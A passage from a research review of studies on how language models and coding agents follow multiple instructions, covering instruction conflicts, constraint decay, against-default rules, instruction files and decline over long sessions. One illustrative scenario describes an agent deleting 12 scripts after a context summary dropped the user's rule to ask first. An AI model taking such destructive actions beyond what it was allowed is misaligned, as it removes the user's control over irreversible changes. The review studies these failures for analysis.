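| Pair of instructions | First alone | Second alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON; title of at most ten words | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly five bullets; "Assumptions" section | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| "Summary:" line; "Confidence:" line | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Three numbered citations; two named sources | 90% | 85% | 5% |
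| At most 50 words; "Reasoning" heading | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The bullet-point conflict probably arises because the Assumptions section needs at least two items, which the model may write as extra bullets on top of the required five. It could have followed both instructions by counting those items towards the five. A developer who tested either instruction alone would have found nothing wrong.

Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of the 216 satisfiable pairs conflict in this way, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. The estimate lies outside the interval, so at least one of these figures needs correcting or explaining. The 12% matches their count for Claude, which had 26 avoidable conflicts, compared with 34 for Gemini and 23 for GPT-5-mini.

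A new instruction can also improve compliance with an old one. Claude followed 42 pairs of instructions more often than its compliance with each instruction alone would predict, and 41 pairs, including the impossible ones, less often. Requests for named sources were especially likely to benefit from other instructions, because a required section gave the model somewhere to put the sources.

Conflicts do not explain the whole decline. If a prompt contained all 22 instructions, a model could avoid every impossible pair by ignoring four instructions. With 20 instructions, the impossible pairs cap compliance at 80% to 90%, depending on which two are missing. All three models scored well below that range. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs but the steepest decline.

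GPT-5-mini's fall from 96% to 20% must come from a load effect, conflicts that the pair tests missed, or both. Anand and Chattaraj attribute it to accumulation, but accumulation in the narrower sense used here can't explain it. Their main measure is the share of individual instructions that a model follows, and accumulation lowers the chance of satisfying a whole list without changing that share.

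Instruction pairs that conflicted in one model also tended to conflict in the others, but only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.28. The ranking of the models also depended on the task. On short programming problems, GPT-5-mini followed 44% of 20 instructions, almost the same as Claude.

### When helpful instructions fail to add up

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, looked for interactions in the code itself. They varied three parts of the prompt:

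- the output format: free-form, JSON or XML (another structured format)
- the persona: none, a developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years' experience
- the urgency: none, a request for care, or an emergency in which someone's job was at risk

This gives 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, combinations. The researchers tried each one on 164 short Python problems with five OpenAI models. They counted a solution as successful if it passed every test, so the study measures task success, not compliance. A persona also isn't a constraint in the usual sense, since nobody can check whether the model kept it.

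For each combination of format f, persona p and urgency u, the interaction is

I = Y_actual − (Y_base + Δf + Δp + Δu)

Y_base is the success rate with the plain prompt, and each Δ is the change in that rate from one addition alone. If the effects add up, I is zero. A negative value means the combined effect is worse than the sum of the separate effects.

The largest shortfall occurred when GPT-4o mini's prompt combined JSON, the senior persona and the request for care. The model solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt and 79.3% with JSON alone. The published predictions imply that the request for care alone added about 8.5 points and the persona alone subtracted about 2.4. Together, the three should have produced a success rate of 85.4%, but the actual rate was 73.2%, 12.2 points lower.

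GPT-4o mini fell 3.0 to 12.2 points short of the prediction on all eight combinations that included a format, a persona and an urgency message. Jadhav and colleagues give this range for the whole GPT-4o family, but the larger GPT-4o was less affected, with results from 0.6 points above the prediction to 8.5 below it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini showed no such pattern and on average did slightly better than predicted. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training of GPT-4.1 to follow instructions made it more robust.

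In most of these shortfalls, the separate gains did not fully add together. None of the eight full combinations brought GPT-4o below its plain-prompt score. GPT-4o mini's two worst combinations scored 0.6 points below its plain prompt, a difference of one problem out of 164. Adding the separate gains can also predict unrealistically high scores. For two combinations, the formula predicted 94.5% for GPT-4o, higher than any of the five models scored with any prompt.

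One smaller combination did lower the score. With JSON and the ordinary developer persona but no urgency message, GPT-4o solved 75.0% of the problems, about four percentage points less than with the plain prompt. Based on the published figures, JSON and this persona lowered the score by a total of about 2.4 points when tested separately, so adding those two losses would have predicted more than half of the drop.

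### Why the studies seem to disagree

Vasileva found hardly any interference between paired constraints, while Anand and Chattaraj found dozens of conflicts. One reason is that Vasileva removed impossible combinations in advance. A more fundamental reason is that the studies compare pairs against different baselines.

Suppose that in every prompt containing both the JSON and ten-word-title instructions, the output follows the JSON instruction and breaks the title one. Neither result varies, so there is no correlation to measure, and Vasileva's test would show only a lower average pass rate for titles. Anand and Chattaraj compare the same result with the 100% that each instruction scored alone, which makes the conflict obvious. Weak correlations between failures therefore do not rule out conflicts in which the same constraint always fails.

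Vasileva also interprets a negative phi as a sign that two constraints go well together, but for pass-or-fail results it means that a model satisfies both less often than their separate pass rates predict. Only one pair had a value below −0.05, so this misinterpretation makes little difference to the results.

In a realistic list, many conflicts between pairs of constraints can look much like a load effect. Eight constraints form 28 pairs and 20 form 190. If 12% of pairs conflict, a list of eight contains three or four conflicts on average and a list of 20 contains about 23. Models would then follow the average constraint less reliably as the list grew, even if length itself did no harm. In Harada and colleagues' code test, for example, the licence notice could have made the code break the line-length limit if the models pasted it in as long lines, but only a test of that pair would show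 whether this happened.

Jadhav and colleagues measured an outcome other than compliance, so their results neither confirm nor refute those of the other two studies. They do show that interactions vary between generations of one company's models.

On this evidence, accumulation is the only one of these effects that must occur in every long list of imperfectly followed constraints. The agent usually follows each constraint less often as well, and some pairs conflict badly. For ordinary instructions, it is still unclear how much of this drop comes from the length of the list and how much from conflicts between constraints.

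### What a before-and-after test would show

All these experiments compare different lists. To find out whether a particular new line breaks an old constraint, a developer would have to run the same tasks many times with and without that line, using the same version of the model, and have a program score each old constraint separately.

Two controls would help to identify the cause. Running the old file a second time shows how much the scores vary by chance. Adding an unrelated line of the same length shows the effect of any extra line. If the new line reduces compliance with an old constraint but the unrelated line doesn't, the new line conflicts with that constraint. If both lines reduce compliance with all the old constraints equally, the cause is a load effect. Detecting a large regression is feasible, since about 140 runs of each version give an 80% chance of noticing that compliance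 with one constraint has fallen from 95% to 85%.

The closest published experiment is in Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 143 of 180 reasoning questions correctly using three lines of instructions. Rong He then gave the same model one of its failures, had it revise the instructions, and scored each revised version on all 180 questions.

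The 27 working revisions repaired 28% of the old failures on average but broke 31% of the correct answers. Correct answers far outnumbered failures, so the score fell by 19 points. Running the original instructions again reproduced all 180 results, so the drop was not due to chance.

More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of room, used the wrong answer format or never gave a final answer. One of the original lines had controlled length and format, and most revisions reworded it. The nine revisions that kept it word for word lost 4.9 points on average, while the others lost 26. Much of the damage therefore came from rewriting an old instruction rather than adding a new one.

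A second experiment placed the format instruction where the model could not edit it. Qwen's revisions then broke only 5% to 7% of correct answers, and revisions of the sound instructions lowered accuracy by at most one point. Changing only the spacing of the text shifted the score by −0.4 to +1.7 points, so losses this small are hard to distinguish from noise.

The first experiment also included a comparison closer to adding lines. Adding three deliberately wrong rules, each meant for one type of question, to the original instructions lowered accuracy from 79% to 53%. A rule to write counts as words, meant only for counting questions, also spoiled answers about coloured objects. Evidently, a narrowly worded instruction can affect work outside its intended scope.

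*Insights Generator* (2026) traces a regression to one line added to an agent's prompt. A program that revised the prompt told the agent to "write your best estimate" when unsure of a spreadsheet value, instead of leaving the cell empty. The agent's score fell from 0.80 to 0.58. In 12 of the 13 tasks that newly failed, the correct answer was an empty cell. The agent had been leaving those cells empty without being told to, so the new line conflicted with an unwritten requirement.

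Larger counts of fixes and breakages are harder to interpret. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), researchers added corrections one at a time to an agent's instructions for spreadsheet work. One correction fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. Most of the broken tasks were unrelated to the failure that the correction addressed. These breakages look like side effects of the edits, but some tasks may also change from pass to fail even if the prompt stays the same.

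The same problem affects He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. On a set of real software bugs, a typical modification repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six, but each agent attempted each task only once. Only 12 of 145 modifications repaired the failure that had prompted them, fewer than the roughly 16 expected if that failure had been no more likely to be repaired than any other.

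Agents can also break old features of a program while keeping every instruction. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten models through chains of coding requests. Language models classified the causes of failure, and attributed 31% of new failures and 48% of the first failures in a chain to damage to existing behaviour. To a user this looks like another problem appearing after one is fixed, but the agent has broken the code rather than an instruction, and a better instruction file might not have prevented it.

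None of these experiments adds one ordinary line to an otherwise unchanged instruction file and then checks which older constraints a coding agent still follows.

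## Do coding agents in realistic projects show the same decline, and which constraints do they drop?

Most of the tests described so far asked a model for one short text or program. A coding agent works in many steps, so it has more chances to notice a broken constraint, but also more ways to break one. Experiments from 2026 show that agents break many constraints even when their code works. Few of these experiments change only the number of constraints, so it is harder to tell whether compliance falls as the list grows.

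### One web server, up to three extra requirements

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) gave agents the same task every time and changed only the requirements on how to do it. Starting from an empty folder, the agent had to write the server for a small publishing site with articles, comments, tags and user profiles. The prompt included the site's API specification, which precisely described the 19 operations the server had to offer and the answers it should return. The prompt also named a web framework, a ready-made base for such programs.

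The researchers then added up to three further requirements:

- *Architecture:* divide the code into four layers, each in its own folder and dependent only on the layer below.
- *Database:* store the data in PostgreSQL or SQLite, two common database systems.
- *Data access:* use a named object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program handle database records as ordinary objects. This requirement appeared only together with a database.

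The eight frameworks and every permitted combination of requirements produced 80 tasks, and each agent tried each task three times. The researchers scored each server by sending it 32 requests and making 291 checks, called assertions, on its answers. Another program searched the code for evidence that the agent had met the extra requirements. The server scored zero if the agent had not met them.

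The study used seven models and two agent programs. Mini-SWE-Agent consists of about 100 lines of code and works only through the command line, while OpenHands has dedicated tools for editing and searching. Eight combinations of model and agent program passed more than half of the assertions when there were no extra requirements:

| Model and agent program | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
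| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands* | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent* | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent* | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent* | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
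| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |

*To save money, the researchers ran these combinations on only 16 of the tasks.

These eight lost an average of 30 percentage points as the number of extra requirements rose from zero to three. Rates of complete success were much lower than the rates in the table. With three requirements, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands passed 78.6% of assertions, but only 8.3% of its runs passed every assertion and met every requirement.

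The choice of framework mattered about as much as the extra requirements. On average across three models and all levels, servers built with Express, Koa and Flask passed about 50% of assertions, compared with 25% for Django, 24% for FastAPI and 19% for Hono. Dente and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Django's and FastAPI's reliance on conventions not spelled out in the code. Hono is designed for a different environment and needed an additional adapter. Express and Hono differed by 33 points, even though naming either one adds only one constraint.

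### Forgotten constraints or harder programming?

As constraints were added, the agents generally still used the required architecture and database, but their servers worked less well. When the researchers removed the zero score for violations and counted only whether the servers worked, no combination's result changed by more than 2.7 points, and the average fall was 28 points instead of 30. Losing track of constraints, which the name "constraint decay" suggests, therefore appears to explain little of the decline.

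The failure analysis supports this reading. Dente and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 222 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax-M2.5. GPT-5.2 attributed only 1% of Qwen's failures and none of MiniMax's to a constraint violation. About 71% were logic errors, in which the server started but behaved incorrectly. Nearly half of these involved the database, usually because a query returned the wrong data or the agent misused the ORM.

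The particular requirement also mattered more than the number. The researchers compared pairs of tasks that differed by a single requirement:

| Added requirement | Average change in assertions passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 points |
| SQLite | −14.3 points |
| Layered architecture | −9.1 points |
| ORM for Python (SQLAlchemy) | −1.5 points |
| ORM for JavaScript (Sequelize) | −0.6 points |

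Adding an ORM requirement did almost no damage, even though it was always at least the second extra requirement. This is evidence that a longer list isn't harmful in itself. GPT-5.2 improved from 27.1% to 48.0% when the ORM was added to the architecture and PostgreSQL requirements. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the library clarified how the agent was meant to access the data.

An agent with no database requirement can store its data in whatever way is easiest. Requiring PostgreSQL makes the program harder to write, in addition to giving the agent another instruction to follow. Sessions also became longer, from an average of 1.0 million tokens read per run with no requirements to 3.1 million with three.

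The code search looks for patterns in the text, so an agent could import the required ORM, write its own database queries anyway and still pass. The count may therefore miss some violations, but there is little evidence that forgotten constraints caused most of the 30-point fall.

Dente and colleagues also set 20 tasks in existing projects that already had a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an ORM. They deleted a feature, such as comments, and asked the agent to restore it. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 50% of attempts with Mini-SWE-Agent and 55% with OpenHands, while GPT-5-mini succeeded in 15% with Mini-SWE-Agent and 48% with OpenHands. The work is therefore difficult in existing projects as well as new ones. Dente and colleagues did not test simpler versions of the same projects, so the results don't show how much the architecture contributed to the difficulty.

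### Constraints that an agent can ignore

Many instructions in real projects concern how the agent works and have little effect on whether the program runs. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested constraints of this kind on 358 tasks from 23 repositories. The tasks came from real GitHub issues, and a language model wrote constraints for each one, about eight per task and 2,836 in total. Typical constraints require the agent to change files only in a certain folder, to reproduce a bug before fixing it, or to report which commands it ran.

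Programs and a language-model judge checked the final code and the record of the agent's actions. The judge agreed with a panel of engineers on 89.4% of a sample. Five engineers reviewed the constraints in 50 tasks and considered 94% of them feasible.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 combinations of ten models and two open-source agent programs, Cline and OpenCode. The table shows six of these combinations. "Everything kept" is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every item on the checklist. Across the benchmark, the checklists include 600 extra items about how constraints relate to each other.

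| Model and agent program | Task success without constraints | Task success with constraints | Per-constraint compliance | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Cline | 45.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 35.5% | 37.4% | 68.9% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Cline | 33.5% | 36.9% | 64.3% | 12.0% |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 36.0% | 35.5% | 60.6% | 6.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Cline | 32.7% | 31.0% | 59.4% | 3.9% |
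| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenCode | 24.3% | 23.2% | 40.7% | 1.7% |

Even the best combination broke 30% of its constraints, and it broke at least one in 81% of tasks. However, adding the constraints hardly changed task success. Across the 14 combinations in the main comparison, task success rose by 0.7 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −4.1 to +4.5.

This result is compatible with *Constraint decay* because the two studies used different kinds of constraint. An agent that follows an instruction to use PostgreSQL has to write a program that works with it, and any mistake shows up in the tests. An agent told to reproduce a bug before fixing it can skip that step and still fix the bug and pass every test. Dente's agents mostly met their requirements and wrote worse servers as a result, while Zhu's agents ignored a large share of theirs and repaired about as much software as before.

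Zhu and colleagues also discarded any constraint that seemed likely to stop the agent from finishing the task, so a large fall in task success was less likely. They caution that unchanged success doesn't prove the constraints were easy to satisfy together, since an agent can solve a task while ignoring them.

Few runs produced a working repair that also met the whole checklist. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode completed 36.3% of tasks and met the whole checklist in 13.8% of those, so only about 5% of its tasks met both standards. Test results alone would have made its success rate appear about seven times as high.

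Claude Opus 4.8's 19% rate of keeping every constraint does not by itself show that constraints interfere with each other. If an agent keeps each of eight constraints 70.1% of the time and failures are independent, it keeps all eight only 6% of the time. The actual rate is higher, probably because some tasks had easier or shorter lists than others.

The agent program can matter as much as the model. Given identical tasks and constraints, GPT-5.4 Mini followed 60.1% of the constraints in OpenCode and 32.4% in Cline. A model's compliance rate in one agent program may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in another.

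Agents reached a similar level of compliance in *ContextCov* (2026), which used 300 repair tasks and generated an AGENTS.md file for each of 12 repositories. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 67.0% compliance when the rules were only in the prompt.

### Which constraints agents drop

In *ANCHOR*, agents were worst at reporting on their work and best at rules about dependencies, the outside libraries that a project uses. These are averages over the main 14 combinations:

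| Kind of constraint | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Output format and reporting | 41.0% |
| Workflow, such as the order of steps | 50.1% |
| Use of tools | 55.7% |
| Testing | 56.6% |
| Environment | 63.2% |
| Implementation | 63.9% |
| Code style | 65.7% |
| Which files to change, and how much | 66.6% |
| Security and dangerous operations | 68.7% |
| Dependencies and build | 72.4% |

The order of the bottom two rows is uncertain because there were only 49 constraints of each kind, but the broader difference is clearer. A cautious agent can often satisfy a limit on which files to change by doing less. It must take the right steps at the right time to follow a workflow, and it must still have a record of those steps at the end to report accurately.

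Agents satisfied instructions that required one step and then another 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for instructions that only joined two requirements. Often the agent did both steps but in the wrong order. The judge was also least reliable in these cases, so part of the gap may be measurement error. In short texts, too, compliance with constraints on structure and order was among the first to fall.

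Zhu and colleagues used a language model to label the likely reason for 20,726 failures. The label was that the agent had not noticed the constraint in 38.2% of cases, had given it too little priority in 21.9%, and had only partly followed it in 14.5%. Just 5.2% were labeled as a lack of ability. These labels are guesses based on the constraint and the judge's comments, since nobody observed what happened inside the agent.

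*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with much longer lists. It tested 12 models three times on each of 60 coding tasks. Each task had several user messages and 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, project files, user messages, and descriptions of tools and skills. Only 10 to 27 rules per task could be scored, because some didn't apply. For example, a rule about commit messages is irrelevant if the agent never needs to commit anything.

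Per-constraint compliance ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Rules on output again had the lowest compliance, at 70.9%, followed by workflow rules at 76.0%, while numerical limits had the highest, at 82.6%. Overall scores were higher than in *ANCHOR*, but the tasks, rules and judges all differ, so the comparison does not show that longer lists are easier to follow.

Most of the failures were omissions, so an agent reviewer that looks only for forbidden changes would miss most violations. Rules that require an action or set a minimum accounted for 77.1% of failures, while prohibitions and maximum limits accounted for 20.8%. This gap arose mainly because most of the rules required something. The failure rates were close, at 23.8% for required actions and minimums and 20.8% for prohibitions and maximums.

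### Rules that go against the model's habits

An agent can satisfy a rule without being influenced by it. If it would have run the tests anyway, it gets a perfect score on an instruction to run them, even though the instruction had no effect. An against-default constraint requires something the model would not do unprompted, so it is a better test of whether instructions affect behaviour.

To identify rules that go against agents' default behaviour, Huang and colleagues removed a rule from the prompt, ran the task on nine models and checked whether the agents broke the missing rule. They assigned a label from this test only when at least five of the nine models agreed. Of the 642 rules in their library, 287 have labels of this kind. The other labels rely on earlier human curation or have no recoverable origin.

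Every model did worse on against-default rules than on the full set:

| Model | All rules | Against-default rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 points |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 points |
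| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 points |

Across all 12 models, compliance with against-default rules averaged 5.8 points lower than compliance with the full set. This understates the effect because against-default rules make up about half of the full set and lower its average. Compliance was roughly 72% for against-default rules and 84% for the remaining rules, a gap of about 12 points.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a GPT-5.2 judge was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts, and it agreed with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, on only 62.1% of 116 comparable cases. The gap itself is more certain, because all 12 models again did worse on against-default rules, by 13.1 points on average, in the part of the data that programs scored without a judge.

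*SWE-Gate* (2026) also withheld a constraint. Four models repaired software both with and without a description of one requirement from code review. GPT-5.5 met the requirement 54.6% of the time even when the prompt left it out, and 70.5% when the prompt included it. The share of its repairs that both worked and met the requirement rose from 41.3% to 52.8%. The other three models gained between 1.0 and 4.9 points. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

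Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, found that how hard a constraint is to follow depends heavily on which of the model's habits it opposes. Tang used 12 programming tasks with six constraints each, and marked two of the six in advance as counter-intuitive, meaning they ruled out the approach a model would probably choose. Several models wrote the code in a three-stage process, and programs checked the results.

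Compliance was 99.8% for ordinary constraints and 90.5% for counter-intuitive ones. Of the 47 failures in 247 completed runs, 46 involved a counter-intuitive constraint. However, 36 of the 47 came from two constraints on the styling of web pages. One required the styling to be in a particular kind of separate file, and models broke it in 17 of 21 runs. The other banned styling written directly into the page elements, and models broke it in 19 of 21 runs.

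Part of that trouble came from the prompt. The task that called for a separate styling file also required the whole answer to be in a single file, so the failure could reflect that conflict as well as the model's habit.

Tang then tested one model, Claude Opus, on eight counter-intuitive constraints unrelated to styling. It never broke seven of them, including bans on common ways of handling logs, file paths and text. It broke the eighth, a ban on Python's `urllib` library, in all nine runs. The model avoided `urllib` for making the web connection but still used it to parse the web address. Models can evidently override many habits when asked, but a small convenience is easier to overlook, especially when the ban covers a whole library and the model treats it as covering only one use.

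Tang found no measurable difference in compliance between constraints written as a line of short tags (97.2%) and constraints written as full sentences (97.0%). The tags shortened the constraint section by 71%.

Against-default constraints are especially relevant to whack-a-mole. Developers often add an instruction because the agent has just done something they didn't want, so the new instruction is likely to oppose one of the agent's habits. An instruction file that grows this way would collect the kind of rule that agents break most often, so average compliance per instruction could fall even if the file's length had no effect.

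### When two sources of instructions disagree

Huang and colleagues ran a separate pilot to see which source of instructions an agent follows when two sources conflict. They wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules and placed the two rules in each pair in different sources. They then swapped the rules, so that a preference for one rule would not look like a preference for its source.

Over 916 runs with nine models, the system prompt, project files and user messages tied for first, with an average rank of 2.2 out of 5. Tool descriptions came next at 3.8, and skill descriptions came last at 4.6. A simple preference for the most recent text does not explain this order, because the user's message is last in the prompt but only ties for first.

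The pilot used only four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models showed the full order. It also measured only which rule agents follow when two conflict, which is narrower than ordinary compliance. In the main experiment, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts, though the two sources contained different rules. Agents can therefore follow an instruction in a skill reliably until it contradicts one in a project file. A developer who moves a rule from CLAUDE.md to a skill may change which instruction the agent follows when the two conflict.

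Agents never read some of the rules they are supposed to follow. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Yang, He and Zhou on open-source projects with a policy on AI contributions. Without a reminder, agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. That count excludes AGENTS.md, which agents load automatically. Violations of such a policy don't measure how well the model remembers rules, because in most runs it had not read the policy.

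### Do instruction files help agents finish the task?

Developers write instruction files partly to make agents more successful, so a file could be worth having even if the agent ignores some of it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether the files help by running agents on the same tasks with and without one. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real software problems, and 138 new ones from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own instruction files.

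The researchers ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini, in Codex. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and Qwen3-30B-Coder in a similar program, Qwen Code. These are the success rates on the new tasks:

| Model | No file | File written by an AI agent | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
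| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Developers' files raised the average by 2.4 points and generated files lowered it by about 2, but either change could be due to chance (p = 0.21 and p = 0.37). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). On SWE-bench Lite, where the researchers could test only generated files, the average fell by half a point.

The files clearly changed the agents' behaviour. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents with a file also ran more tests and searched more of the repository. Generated files increased the cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. When the researchers removed the testing section from GPT-5.2's generated files, the average cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with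 no significant change in success.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agents followed the instructions, but that most of the information was redundant because the agents could find it elsewhere in the repository. To check this, the researchers deleted the other documentation and repeated the test without Claude Code. Generated files then improved success by 2.7 points on average. The developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, and file length had no clear relationship with success or cost.

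*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Letting the agent look up topics in a set of files when it needed them did not detectably improve results either. The study had only 17 tasks from three repositories, which gave it just a 57% chance of detecting even a true effect of 30 points.

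Khatri examined the attempts that nearly passed and found that they failed more from a lack of programming skill than from a lack of information. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after the token had failed. General advice about the repository would not have corrected that choice. In another repository, however, the file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, although there were too few tasks to rule out chance.

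Task success is therefore a poor test of whether an instruction file works. A developer may want an agent to use `uv`, avoid slow tests or leave certain files alone, even if none of this helps it fix more bugs. Task success can also hide harm. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex followed outdated instruction files in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a sentence to prevent it.

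### Which experiments change the number of constraints

The studies differ in what they can say about a growing list:

| Study | Constraints in each condition | Outcome compared between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dente and colleagues | A framework plus 0, 1, 2 or 3 more | Whether the server works |
| *SWE-Gate* | 0 or 1 review requirement | Compliance and task success |
| Zhu and colleagues | None or about 8 | Task success |
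| Gloaguen and colleagues | No file or a whole file | Task success, cost and behaviour |
| Khatri | No file, a whole file, or files on demand | Task success and efficiency |
| Huang and colleagues | 25 to 35 | None: one level only |
| Tang | 6 | None: one level only |

*Constraint decay* is the only one of these that adds requirements step by step, and it stops at three. Huang's lists are closer in size to a real instruction file, but they have no shorter versions for comparison. An 80% compliance rate with 30 rules could result from the list's length, or the agent might have broken the same rules if given them one at a time.

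*ANCHOR* provides some indirect evidence, because its tasks vary in how many linked constraints they contain. In Cline, agents kept every constraint in 9.4% of the tasks with the fewest constraints and links, and in 2.7% of those with the most. In OpenCode, the share fell from 11.2% to 4.2%. Accumulation alone would cause such a fall, since each added constraint is another one that agents can break. Per-constraint compliance stayed between 57% and 68% as groups of linked constraints grew from two to five, with no steady decline. That is some evidence against a strong load effect, but the range is narrow and the tasks also differed in other ways.

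Similarly, McMillan detected no effect on compliance from varying the structure of instruction files across 1,650 Claude Code sessions (*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, 2026). *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) lists length and the position of instructions among the features that made a negligible difference. But a longer file may not contain more constraints that apply to the task, so these results don't establish what happens when a developer adds more of those constraints.

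*TellOnce* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. Its agents learned rules from users' corrections and then received either all the rules or only those relevant to the current task. Giving agents only the relevant rules reduced violations in all six settings, by 1.0 to 4.8 points, while task scores changed by at most 0.6 points. Irrelevant rules therefore seem to reduce agents' compliance somewhat, but much less than the steepest declines in single-response tests would suggest. The comparison cannot separate the effect of having fewer rules from the effect of removing irrelevant ones, because the shorter set left out only rules that the task did not need.

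## Why do constraints weaken as a session grows longer?

During a coding agent's session, the number of constraints in force grows as users add requests, and so does the amount of other text, such as source files, command output and the agent's earlier messages. Because the two usually grow together, a developer who sees the agent break an old rule late in a session can't easily tell which increase caused it.

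A developer might start a session with, "Clean up the old database scripts, but don't delete any without asking me." At first the rule is only a few hundred tokens back, and the agent asks before each deletion. It then reads 40 files, runs the tests several times and fixes two bugs. By then, 90,000 tokens of code and logs separate the rule from the agent's next step, although the developer hasn't added any constraints.

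The history then approaches the limit of the context window, so the agent program replaces it with a one-page summary. The summary lists 12 scripts that still need removing but leaves out the instruction to ask first, and the agent deletes all 12. The model could still have followed the instruction while it was far back in the history, but replacing the history with the summary removed it from the prompt.

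### One fixed constraint in a growing conversation

Developers often report that agents follow a rule less as a session goes on, even though it is still in the prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that runs the tests after every edit for the first few turns and later stops. To measure the effect of length, researchers need to keep the constraints fixed while the conversation grows longer.

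In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how well models followed constraints over 50-turn chats. They took constraints from real conversations, such as a ban on pronouns, and discarded any that models usually satisfied unprompted. Ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then answered questions from simulated users. When the user gave one constraint in the first message and never added another, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Gemini, the best model, fell by at most 12%.

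In another version, the user replaced the constraint every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. The models could therefore still follow a new instruction after a long history, but they had trouble with older ones. Accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

Some of the decline in the single-constraint test may have occurred simply because the researchers cut the oldest turns, possibly including the constraint, when a chat outgrew a model's context window. Those cuts can't explain the 27% drop in average accuracy in a mixed test, where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns. However, the number of constraints also varied in that test.

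Coding agents show a less regular decline. In McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, Claude Code was told to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment, which it never wrote without the rule. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in the same session. At that rate, an 80% chance of compliance would fall to about 69% ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data, so it still needs to be checked in a study designed to test it.

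The trend also differed greatly between tasks. The odds of compliance fell by 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard, but showed no steady decline when it built a login system. On the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while it stayed high in page and layout files. In sessions with any omission, the median first omission came at the fourth function, so many failures began before the session had grown long.

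Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, kept eight formatting rules fixed while agents investigated a server fault. The agents read the rules in a policy file at turn 2. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long incident report, and a program checked it. These are the results for Mistral Large 3:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 13 | Turn 25 |
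|---|---|---|---|
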